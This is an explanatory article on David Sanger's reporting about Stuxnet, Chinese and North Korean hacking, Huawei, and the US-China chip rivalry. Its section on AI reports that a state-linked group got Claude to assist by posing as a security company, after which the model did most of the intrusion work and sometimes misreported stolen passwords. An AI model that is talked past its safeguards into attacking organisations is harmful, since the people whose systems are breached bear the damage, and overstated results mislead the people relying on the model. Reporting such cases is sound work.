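# David E. Sanger's reporting on AI, cyber conflict and the US-China rivalry

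## Sanger's career and how he reports on secret operations

David E. Sanger is an American journalist who covers the White House and national security for The New York Times. He joined the paper in 1982, two months after graduating from Harvard, and has worked there since. He started as a business reporter in the early days of Silicon Valley, spent six years in Japan, where he became Tokyo bureau chief, and then moved to Washington, where he has covered every president since Bill Clinton. He was on three Times teams that won Pulitzer Prizes, for work on the causes of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Clinton administration's fights over technology exports to China, and Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. He teaches a course on national security and the press at Harvard's Kennedy School with the political scientist Graham Allison.

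Sanger has written four books. *The Inheritance* (2009) covers the foreign problems Barack Obama inherited from George W. Bush, and *Confront and Conceal* (2012) covers Obama's covert wars. In *The Perfect Weapon* (2018), Sanger argues that states have adopted cyberattacks as a way to hurt each other short of war. In *New Cold Wars* (2024), written with Mary K. Brooks, he argues that the United States is back in open rivalry with China and Russia at once. HBO turned *The Perfect Weapon* into a documentary in 2020. The Aspen Security Forum's biography, *David Sanger*, also lists *New Cold Wars* as an HBO film, apparently by mistake. Sanger's first-person biography, The Conference Board's *David Sanger*, lists his second HBO film as *Year One*, about Joe Biden's first year in office. HBO showed that film in 2022, two years before *New Cold Wars* was published.

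Much of Sanger's work concerns cyberweapons, computer code built to damage, disable or take over another party's systems. Such code usually gets in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software or hardware. Engineers can often work out what the code does, but attribution, or establishing who carried out the attack, is much harder from the code alone. Governments that know who did it classify the answer, so a reporter has to find people willing to talk.

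Sanger interviews current and former officials, often for a year or more on a single subject, and most of them speak on condition of anonymity. He takes his findings to the government before publication. He writes in a note on sources in *Confront and Conceal* that he discussed the risks with senior officials and, at their request and after consulting his editors, withheld a limited number of details that could have endangered current or planned operations, so readers cannot judge those omissions.

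Sanger mostly keeps his own views out of his news articles. He also writes analysis pieces for the Times, in which he gives his own interpretation of why a government made a choice or how an event fits into its history. In his Conference Board biography, he says he tries to stick to "reporting and analysis, not opinion" in talks, broadcasts and podcasts. He goes further than that in his books and lectures, where he argues for theses of his own.

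### Olympic Games

His best-known report appeared on 1 June 2012, adapted from *Confront and Conceal*. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, Sanger (2012) described Olympic Games, a secret American and Israeli operation against Iran's nuclear programme, and identified it as the source of Stuxnet. Security companies had found Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), in 2010 and had analysed it since without settling who made it. Sanger drew on eighteen months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would let him use their names, and with outside experts.

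In Sanger's account, the idea of sabotaging Iran's Natanz plant with code dates from 2006. Bush was reluctant to order a military strike, and the CIA's earlier attempts to slip faulty parts into Iran's supplies had achieved little. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit inside US Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in proposing the sabotage. Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges that spin at supersonic speed.

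The attackers first mapped the computers that ran the centrifuges by getting a piece of code called a beacon into them. Over some months, the beacon recorded how everything connected and sent the results back to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA and Israel's Unit 8200 then wrote the worm together. The Americans valued the Israelis' skill and their knowledge of Natanz, but they also hoped that Israel would hold off from bombing the plant if it could see from the inside that the sabotage was working.

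The Americans ran their tests on centrifuges of the same Pakistani design as Iran's, including some that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had surrendered in 2003. They spread the tests across several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not guess the purpose. Late in Bush's term, officials laid out the rubble of a centrifuge on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

Natanz's control computers had no connection to the internet, a precaution that engineers call an air gap. Spies, along with unwitting engineers and maintenance workers, carried the worm across it on thumb drives. Once inside, by Sanger's account, the worm did no damage for weeks while it recorded normal operations. Then it sped the centrifuges up or slowed them down so abruptly that they broke, while the control room kept receiving signals that all was well. The Iranians suspected bad parts and bad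 engineers, and fired people. Eventually they distrusted their instruments enough to post staff in the plant to radio back what they saw.

Obama kept the programme at Bush's urging and approved it step by step. In the summer of 2010, Cartwright and two CIA leaders told him that the worm was loose. They said an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges, and that the engineer had then taken the computer out of Natanz and connected it to the internet. Biden, then vice president, blamed the Israelis. Obama ordered the attacks to continue, and Sanger wrote that within a week a new version knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. The administration estimated that the attacks had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years, but some experts inside and outside the government doubted the delay was that long.

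### The account against the code

Larry Constantine, a software designer who had worked on Siemens's programming tools for industrial controllers, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2012 that the escape was impossible as Sanger described it. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quoted his argument at length. An infected controller holds only the payload, the instructions that act on the centrifuge motors. It does not hold the part of Stuxnet that infects ordinary computers, so it cannot infect a laptop plugged into it. Constantine added that the worm could travel only over local networks and removable media, not by itself over the internet, and that it had never spread widely.

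Constantine was wrong about how far Stuxnet spread. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reported about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010, at addresses in more than 155 countries, with some 60 per cent in Iran. In a comment under Schneier's post, Constantine conceded that he might have some details wrong but stood by his point about the controller, and he seems to be right about that. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who did much of the early decoding, gives the same technical reason. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) wrote that the escape makes a good story, but "it cannot be true".

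Stuxnet's own records make it fairly clear what happened instead, because the worm stored a list of the machines it had passed through. Symantec used those lists to trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them, with varying confidence, as industrial firms, several of them specialists in automation. The big outbreak started in March 2010 at one of these firms, Behpajooh in Isfahan. In April the worm moved from there to a network that Kaspersky's analysts took to be Iran's largest steelmaker, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Grooten (2014) summed up the logs in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, writing that every infection began outside Natanz. The attackers had infected contractors to get the worm into the plant, and it spread more widely from those contractors.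 Researchers recovered only a sample of the infections, so somebody may also have carried a copy out of Natanz, but the logs can be explained without that.

Near the top of the article, Sanger states the escape from Natanz as fact, and he attributes it to the briefers only much further down. He may still have reported the White House meeting accurately, if the briefers gave the president that false explanation. Langner, responding in 2012, called Sanger the best-informed journalist on Iran's nuclear programme he had talked to and found the broad picture consistent with his own results. But the escape detail sounded to him like a source shifting the blame for a side effect of the design.

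Sanger's account of the false readings needs a smaller correction. He describes centrifuges spinning out of control in 2008 behind replayed signals, but this combines two separate attacks that Langner found in the code. Almost everyone who wrote about Stuxnet made the same mistake. The older attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and it recorded normal sensor values and played them back. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates it to late 2007. The later attack, on rotor speeds, simply suspended the controller's normal program, so any display would have kept showing the last speed before the attack. Operators would have seen reassuring numbers in both cases.

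The date of the damage is a more serious problem for Sanger's account. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, months before anyone discovered the worm. Sanger gives the same number but attributes the loss to Obama's decision to continue the operation after the worm escaped. That decision could not have caused the loss if the centrifuges had already broken by February 2010. Inspectors also counted about 1,000 more centrifuges at work in November 2010 than in their previous report, and the newest variant in Symantec's collection dates from April of that year. A later version might have gone uncollected because it never left Natanz, so later damage remains possible. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet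 only a reasonable explanation for the breakage, since a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed.

The attribution has held up much better than the mechanics. Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick of The Washington Post also reported from officials that American and Israeli experts were behind the attack, as Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) recorded that same weekend. Sanger also wrote that Olympic Games appeared to be the first sustained American use of cyberweapons against another country's infrastructure, which may turn out to be wrong. In 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, a sabotage tool that corrupts high-precision calculations. SecurityWeek reported that it was used in a 2005 attack and that its name appears in a leaked set of NSA tools. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it probably American and wrote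 that its target was Iran. If he is right, the sabotage by code began before 2006, the starting date Sanger's sources gave him.

### Two disputes over publication

The 2012 article set off a federal leak investigation. According to Harte's *Retired U.S. general pleads guilty to lying to FBI* (2016), FBI agents questioned Cartwright about Sanger's book that year. He told them he had not provided classified information, and in October 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of making false statements. The maximum sentence was five years. WBOI (2016) reported an agreed recommendation of no more than six months, but by January prosecutors wanted two years, according to The Intercept's *Obama’s Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist* (2017). Obama pardoned him on 17 January 2017, before he was sentenced. Cartwright said he had never been the source and had only confirmed information that reporters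 brought to him, according to Slate's *Obama Pardons His “Favorite General”* (2017).

Because the charge was lying, no court ruled on whether talking to Sanger was itself a crime. But the case suggests that his story had a factual basis. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty* ties the false statements to an unauthorised disclosure of classified information, and prosecutors do not usually spend four years investigating the leak of a made-up story.

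Accused of receiving a leak about the operation, Sanger told the broadcaster Jake Tapper, in an interview that emptywheel's *StuxNet* quotes, that the real leaker was the programming mistake that let the worm out for anyone to study. That answers the charge only in part, because the worm's spread, whatever route it took, revealed that somebody was attacking Iran but not who. Sanger's article noted that the analysts who dissected the code had reached no conclusion about who was responsible.

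In June 2019, Sanger and his Times colleague Nicole Perlroth reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning to Moscow. They also wrote that officials had hesitated to brief President Trump in detail because they feared he might cancel the operation or mention it to foreigners. Trump called the story a "virtual act of treason" and also said it was untrue, claims that are hard to reconcile. The Times replied that it had described the article to the government before publication and that Trump's national security officials had raised no concerns.

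That reply is a strong defence against the charge of treason, but it also gives critics of Sanger's method their best argument. If officials did not mind Russia reading about the code in its grid, perhaps they wanted Russia to read about it, a possibility Sanger and Perlroth raised in the article. Langner suspected something similar about Olympic Games. He thought Sanger's sources had been eager to boast, and he pointed out that exposure can be useful because a country cannot show off a cyberweapon at a military parade. In 2012 Republicans such as Senator John McCain suspected that the White House wanted the exposure to make Obama look tough in an election year.

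The usual defense of relying on unnamed officials is that nobody discusses a classified operation on the record, so the story could not be reported without them, and that a careful reporter checks sources with different interests against each other. Sanger did a good deal of this in 2012. His sources came from several governments, he printed doubts about how much the sabotage had achieved, and he included an unflattering Situation Room scene in which the president gets hedged answers and the vice president fumes at an ally. The method worked less well for the technical details, which the people in the room had heard secondhand. Symantec's infection data, published sixteen months before the article ran, offered an outside check on those details, and Sanger quotes a Symantec vice president in the article.

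## Cyberattack as a weapon short of war

Sanger explained the thesis of his book *The Perfect Weapon*, that cyberattack is now the main weapon short of war, in a New York talk in January 2019 (transcript in Carnegie Council, *The Perfect Weapon*, 2019). Few governments would fight the United States or its bigger allies in open battle, because they know they would lose. A cyberattack lets them do some damage anyway and control how much, betting that Washington will not be able to decide whether it is vandalism, sabotage or an act of war.

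The argument holds only if attackers can hide, code can do some of what bombs do, and the weapons are cheap enough for many countries to build. Sanger also holds that the United States gave others an excuse by going first, and that nobody has found a good way to deter these attacks. His reporting supports some of these claims much better than others.

### Tracing Unit 61398

In February 2013, Sanger, Nicole Perlroth and David Barboza reported that one of the world's busiest hacking groups appeared to be a unit of the Chinese army. Their article, carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *China's army is seen as tied to hacking against United States* (2013), drew on a study by Mandiant, an American company that removes intruders from corporate networks. Mandiant had tracked the group for more than six years and counted 141 attacks, the earliest in 2006.

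Mandiant linked separate break-ins to one group mostly because the hackers reused the same malware, web domains and internet addresses against many victims. It traced the addresses to the neighbourhood around Unit 61398's 12-storey headquarters in the Pudong district of Shanghai. Kevin Mandia, the company's founder, said that more than 90 per cent of the attacks his staff had followed came from that neighbourhood.

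Because the victims had given Mandiant full access to their systems, its investigators could also watch the intruders type. Some hackers were easier to identify because they used their attack connections to log in to Facebook and Twitter, which China's firewall blocks for ordinary citizens. One had a password that seemed to be based on his unit's designation. Mandiant also found an internal China Telecom memo about installing fibre-optic lines for the unit.

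None of this evidence placed a hacker inside the building. Mandiant argued that the only alternative was absurd, since it required a second large organisation of Chinese speakers to have run the same campaign for years just outside the unit's gates. Mandiant's study, *APT1*, relied entirely on unclassified evidence. The reporters then took it to American officials, who told them that US intelligence had been tapping the unit's activity for years. The article is easier to trust than the one on Olympic Games because outsiders could check the technical half. China's defence ministry had already called such accusations "unprofessional and groundless". The reporters also disclosed that the Times had hired Mandiant to investigate a break-in at the paper and was discussing further business with it.

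No one publicly accused the hackers for about seven years, although Washington knew about them for part of that time. A secret State Department cable from November 2008 described the group's attacks. Officials kept quiet partly for diplomatic reasons and partly because they wanted to keep watching the group. The US government's silence therefore created some of the deniability that Sanger describes.

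### What the 2015 agreement changed

In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five members of the unit, a step the Council on Foreign Relations called the most direct confrontation yet over Chinese state hacking. In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack businesses to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies, or knowingly support anyone who did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying on governments. American officials had long insisted on the distinction between such spying and commercial theft, and the Congressional Research Service thought China appeared to be accepting it for the first time.

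In *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, Sanger (2016) pointed out that the 2015 US-China cyber agreement left room for the theft of security-clearance files on some 22 million Americans from the Office of Personnel Management. The Obama administration had never publicly blamed China for that theft.

Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen 90 per cent in two years, citing a study by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. That study, *Redline Drawn* (2016), covers 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups between early 2013 and mid-2016. It dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their deal. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the deal.

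The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The timing does fit the May 2014 indictment and Xi's campaign to tighten control of the army and stop officers using state resources for private gain. FireEye credited both, along with the public exposure of Chinese hacking, but one company's data isn't enough to separate these causes. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, mostly among its customers, and it found that the remaining hackers had become more careful, so some of the decline may reflect fewer detections rather than fewer break-ins.

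American officials told Sanger that much of the hacking had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies, which could describe stealing a satellite design as national security work. Later events support their account. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long campaign of commercial theft, and American officials accused China of breaking its pledge. Exposure seems to have made the Chinese more disciplined, at least for a while, without persuading them to stop.

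### North Korea's missiles

Olympic Games is Sanger's main example of a cyberattack used in place of an air strike. His second example, the sabotage of North Korean missile tests, is much harder to establish. In March 2017 he and William Broad, a science reporter at the Times, wrote that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on the tests. The article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), attributes the order to the poor record of traditional missile defence. The United States had spent $300 billion on it since the 1950s, and interceptors still failed in 56 per cent of their flight tests. The Pentagon wanted to stop missiles before launch or in the first seconds of flight, which it calls "left of launch". The methods under discussion included malware, lasers and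 signal jamming, so a missile that failed this way was not necessarily hacked.

North Korean missiles soon began to fail often. The two reporters gave a failure rate of 88 per cent for the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile that could reach the American base on Guam. That figure is based on few tests. The Times's follow-up article a month later, published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken*, reports that North Korea tested the Musudan eight times in 2016 and succeeded once.

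Jeffrey Lewis, who studies missile programmes at the Middlebury Institute in California, thought the idea of American sabotage was a comforting story. He replied in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?* (Lewis, 2017) that the missiles were failing because North Korea was developing so many new ones. From a colleague's database he counted 66 missiles launched since the start of 2014, of which 51 had worked. Twelve of the 15 failures came from four new systems. The Scuds and Nodongs that North Korea planned to use against American forces in South Korea and Japan worked well.

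Lewis lists five Musudan failures where the Times has seven, but he also lists two failures of an unidentified intercontinental missile. The totals would agree if those two were the other Musudan failures in the Times's count. Without the eight Musudan tests, 50 of the remaining 58 missiles on his list of 66 worked. This is a real objection to any claim that the United States was making North Korean missiles fail in general. It doesn't settle much about the Musudan, because a saboteur would pick the newest and most threatening missile, which is also the one bad engineering would be most likely to ruin.

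The two sides also disagree about how often missile tests normally fail. Experts told the Times that 5 to 10 per cent of developmental flights go wrong. Lewis replied that the American Redstone, which later carried the first American into space, failed in nine of its first ten launches. He also asked why Iran's missiles kept flying, when Iran and North Korea shared so much missile technology that a saboteur could hardly hack one country's missiles without hacking the other's.

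An intruder can hack a missile's guidance only if the missile contains a computer running software. Nautilus Institute's *Could cyber attacks defeat North Korean missile tests?* warned that such hacking is harder than the Times article suggested, because rockets differ so much in how they steer. John Schilling, an expert on the programme quoted in the follow-up, had seen nothing that pointed specifically to cyberattack and thought imported parts were an easier target.

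Sanger and Broad had published many of these doubts. Their follow-up acknowledged that people inside US Cyber Command and the NSA could rarely tell whether sabotage had brought down a particular missile. O'Donnell's *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed* reports that Bob Woodward later wrote that the attacks had a "mixed" success rate. The programme's existence is therefore fairly well established, but its effect is unknown. Sanger left the doubts out of his 2019 talk, saying that the missiles had been falling into the sea until Kim Jong Un worked out what was happening and switched to a different technology. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles in July and November 2017, so any delay was short.

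Even a successful programme might be a bad idea, because it could provoke the use of force instead of substituting for it. A country that fears for its missiles has a reason to fire them early. Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal raise this danger in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019), and Sanger made the same point in a 2018 Harvard Gazette interview, *Stirrings of a new nuclear arms race*.

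### Shotgiant and the campaign against Huawei

American officials had warned for years that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment, might build back doors into its products for Chinese spies. In *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*, Sanger and Perlroth (2014) reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. They used documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, which Der Spiegel also published.

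The operation, called Shotgiant, began in 2007, and by 2010 the NSA had broken into the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. It collected the communications of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer. One aim was to find out whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military, but the leaked documents do not show whether it did. The other was to learn how Huawei's equipment worked, so that the NSA could get into the networks of countries that bought it. An analyst listed Iran, Pakistan and Cuba among the targets. The NSA could also use this access for attacks if the president ordered them.

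The White House replied that it did not pass what it collected to American companies. This distinguished American spying from that of Unit 61398, which had stolen blueprints and negotiating plans from businesses, but not from what Washington later feared Huawei would do. From about 2018, Washington pressed its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that whoever builds a network can spy on it or shut it down. Shotgiant was a plan to do that with Huawei's own equipment. Sanger told his Carnegie audience that he had "a little bit of a hard time" with American preaching on the subject, and that nobody had found an example of Huawei doing what Washington feared.

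Sanger was right about the double standard, but that doesn't make the fear of Huawei unfounded. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2014), in *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration*, called the revelations a devastating rebuttal to American complaints. The security technologist Schneier (2014), in *NSA Hacks Huawei*, quoted him and added that China was almost certainly using Huawei equipment to spy too. If anything, Shotgiant strengthens the technical case against buying from a rival, because the NSA thought this kind of access was worth years of work. Sanger also doubted in 2019 that bans would help much, since a Huawei network in Canada would carry American traffic anyway. Australia had already banned the company from 5G by then. Britain followed in July 2020, after its security officials concluded that new American limits on Huawei's chip supply meant they could no longer vouch for the equipment.

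### Stolen code

According to Sanger, Obama worried that other countries would use American attacks to justify their own. Sanger says this happened, citing Iran's later attacks on American banks, a Las Vegas casino and the oil company Saudi Aramco, where it wiped 30,000 computers. These attacks did come after Olympic Games, but no one can show that Iran would have held back without it.

The spread of actual code is easier to prove. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were. In April 2017 they released EternalBlue, which used a Windows vulnerability to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. In May a worm called WannaCry used it to lock computers around the world and demand payment, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The United States and Britain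 blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers built the same tool into NotPetya, which they planted in the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. It destroyed data at companies far outside Ukraine, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion.

Sanger covered the leak and its results with Perlroth and other colleagues, and he treats it as a failure of the NSA to guard its own arsenal. The criticism is fair, but it leaves out that poor maintenance caused much of the harm. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw in March, a month before the leak, and WannaCry spread through machines whose owners had not installed it. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen cyberweapon also loses much of its value once everyone has patched the flaw.

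After the NotPetya attack, the food company Mondelez claimed about $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, which refused to pay on the ground that the attack was an act of war. Asked about the case at the Carnegie Council, Sanger said that an attack by a state you are not at war with did not sound like an act of war to him, and that the government had no definitions to offer.

Sanger is less convincing on cost. He told the same audience that a good cyberweapon takes some people in their twenties, a little stolen NSA code and a box of Red Bull. That may be enough to wipe hard drives, but Olympic Games took two intelligence services, spies in Iran and a working copy of the target's machinery. In a line from the book that the reviewer Warwick quotes, Sanger counted more than thirty countries with effective cyber forces, up from three or four a decade earlier. Most of them could probably wipe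 hard drives but not carry out an operation like Olympic Games.

### Deterrence and the two Typhoons

In 2014 North Korea wiped about 70 per cent of Sony Pictures' computers to stop a comedy about killing its leader. Obama responded with sanctions that Sanger doubts the North Koreans noticed. Around the same time, Russian hackers were inside the State Department and White House networks, and Obama did not publicly accuse them because his officials regarded the hacking as normal espionage. Sanger makes the reasonable guess that Vladimir Putin concluded it would be safe to hack the Democratic National Committee as well.

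The SolarWinds hack gave Biden a chance to do better than Obama had. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. In April 2021 Biden publicly named the SVR, expelled ten Russian diplomats and restricted trading in Russian government debt. By October Microsoft had caught the SVR targeting hundreds more companies and organisations, which Sanger reported under the headline *Ignoring Sanctions, Russia Renews Broad Cybersurveillance Operation*.

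The SVR operation that Biden punished stole information, which the NSA also does. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that an act of war must be violent, force the enemy to do something and serve a political purpose, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed cyberattacks as espionage, sabotage or subversion, which are all much older than computers. Sanger partly agrees, since he says "short of war" and concedes that much of the activity is surveillance, which he finds "not especially interesting". Yet Unit 61398, Shotgiant and SolarWinds are all mainly cases of spying, and code that only copies files is not a weapon. The book's title fits the sabotage cases better than the rest. These weapons have also not been very effective at making opponents give in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *North Korea's Offensive Cyber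 Program Might Be Good* notes that no North Korean operation has made a government back down.

Rid's categories help distinguish two Chinese campaigns to which Microsoft gave similar names. Volt Typhoon, which Microsoft and Western governments exposed in May 2023, got into power, water, transport and communications systems in the United States and on Guam. The intruders were hard to detect because they mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, and American agencies said in 2024 that they had kept some of their access for at least five years. Water utilities hold few secrets that would justify such a long effort, and the agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt these systems in a crisis. In July 2023 Sanger and his colleague Julian Barnes reported officials' fear that China could cut off power and water to military bases and slow an American response to an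 attack on Taiwan.

Salt Typhoon, which came to light in 2024, aimed to gather information. The hackers entered AT&T, Verizon and other telephone companies, where they could collect records of who called whom and listen to the calls of a small number of people in politics and government. They also reached the systems that the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, from which China could have learned which of its spies the FBI was watching. In August 2025 the FBI said that the campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries. China denies conducting either campaign, although The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva, had indirectly linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

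Deterrence failed to keep either group out, but it may be why China has not, as far as anyone has shown, used Volt Typhoon's access to turn anything off. The United States has prepared similar attacks. Sanger described a plan called Nitro Zeus to shut down Tehran's electricity and communications on the first day of a war with Iran, and he and Perlroth had reported the American code in Russia's grid. Such code looks a lot like the start of an attack to whoever finds it, so the restraint may not be very stable.

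### What AI adds

In September 2023 Sanger and Steven Lee Myers reported an early Chinese attempt to use AI in an influence operation. After wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, accounts that researchers tied to China claimed that the United States had started the fires with a secret "weather weapon", and illustrated the claim with pictures that appeared to be AI-generated. The episode raised concern that the same methods would be used widely in the 2024 American election.

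Foreign governments did use AI in that campaign, but the effect was smaller than many had feared. American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI was helping Russia and Iran produce material faster but had not yet transformed what they could do. Meta found that AI content made up less than one per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Both findings concern the volume and speed of material produced with the models available in 2024. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that pointed to a more personal approach. The company had built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and was developing AI personas that could adapt to the people they talked to. The documents did not show it running a campaign against American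 voters.

AI has changed hacking quickly. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had shut down accounts used by hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, who had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translating papers, fixing code and drafting deceptive emails. Microsoft had not seen any new kind of attack at that point, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a new kind of attack on about thirty organisations. The group got Claude to comply by posing as a security company testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did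 not work.

This makes Sanger's claim that cyberattacks are cheap more plausible than it was in 2018. Skilled people were the main expense in campaigns like Unit 61398's, which needed someone at a keyboard for every victim. Attackers attempting sabotage on the scale of Olympic Games would still have to learn how a particular plant works and what would break it.

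## Advanced chips as a front in the rivalry with China

Cyberattacks suit countries that would lose an open fight with the United States. But the United States holds the stronger position in advanced chips, because its companies design the best ones and China wants to buy them. In *New Cold Wars*, Sanger and Brooks describe how Washington came to use that position against China, which it had expected to win over through trade.

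After the Soviet Union collapsed, Sanger says, Washington assumed that China and Russia would join the West on Western terms. Russia had oil and gas to sell and China was growing rich on exports, so neither seemed likely to risk a confrontation. In the Wilson Center's *China's Rise and Russia's Invasion*, an interview with Sanger and his co-author Brooks, he blames the mistake on poor intelligence, wishful thinking and a tendency to assume that rivals weigh costs and benefits as Americans do. His example of wishful thinking is Angela Merkel, who backed a new gas pipeline from Russia the year after Vladimir Putin seized Crimea. Some former officials asked Sanger and Brooks whether Washington should have left China and Russia out of the international order altogether. Brooks thinks that is something of a false choice, since a third course might have turned out differently.

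Sanger writes "wars" in the plural because the United States now has two major adversaries, which increasingly but uneasily work together. The contest with the Soviet Union involved one enemy and was mostly military. The two societies barely traded, and Sanger jokes that Americans could have lived without the caviar and vodka. China and the United States depend on each other for far more. Brooks doubts that isolation and containment can work between economies so entangled, or that countries such as India will let the great powers decide their future. This dependence also makes chips useful as leverage, because a government can cut off supplies only to a country that buys from it.

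Reviewers mostly accepted Sanger's broad picture. The historian Michael Kimmage, in CSIS's *From Cold War to Cold Wars*, praised the book's clarity and its account of how Joe Biden's team tied industrial policy to Asia policy. He also argued that technology decided much of the first Cold War too, because the Soviet Union never recovered from the American surge in computers and microchips in the 1970s. This weakens Sanger's contrast with the past. Kimmage expects China to be much harder to outpace.

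Kimmage disputes several of Sanger's judgements. Sanger treats the full invasion of Ukraine as only a matter of timing once the world had underreacted to Crimea. Kimmage finds this too linear, since not everything Putin does is a response to the West. He also thinks Sanger is too gloomy in calling a negotiated end to the war all but inevitable. He rejects the claim that "globalization is out", arguing that countries are rerouting their trade rather than giving it up. The Cipher Brief's favourable *Book Review* notes that the story was changing daily as Sanger finished writing.

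### Taiwan's factories and the CHIPS Act

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors designed by Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, as well as those designed by Apple and most other leading firms. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, with the rest in South Korea. Sanger and Brooks visited TSMC's chairman and asked how long the company could go on supplying both China and the United States. Sanger has since argued, on the podcast introduced in GZERO Media's *The next era of global superpower competition*, that chip factories matter more to national security than aircraft carriers.

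Taiwanese officials sometimes call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China needs the chips too and would be hurt by a war, and because the United States has an extra reason to defend Taiwan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not run the factories, which depend on a constant flow of materials, software and engineering help from abroad. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and it may not care enough about chips to be deterred. Export controls also weaken the deterrent, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose in a war. For the United States, a blockade could cut off the supply of chips even without an invasion.

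Congress tried to reduce that risk with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. It set aside $52.7 billion for the industry, including $39 billion for building and equipping factories, with most of the rest for research. It also gave companies a tax credit of 25 per cent on their investments in chip plants, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. Companies that take the grants may not expand advanced production in China for ten years. The Commerce Department's awards included up to $7.9 billion for Intel and up to $6.6 billion for TSMC. President Trump called the act a "horrible, horrible thing", and in August 2025 his administration turned Intel's unpaid grants into a government stake of about 10 per cent in the company.

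The act has so far given the United States a second source for some advanced chips, but a blockade of Taiwan would still cut off most of the supply. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, and a year later Nvidia showed the first wafer made there for Blackwell, its newest generation of AI chips at the time. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC started making 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and plans to make them in Arizona only towards the end of the decade. In November 2026 AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) still described the H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute with China, as a product TSMC makes in Taiwan.

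### How the chip limit works

In late August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter ordering it to stop selling its A100 chip to Chinese customers, which put about $400 million of sales at risk, according to The Wire China (2023). A general rule followed in October. It covers chips made in Taiwan because TSMC uses American software and machinery, and Washington claims authority over any advanced chips made with them.

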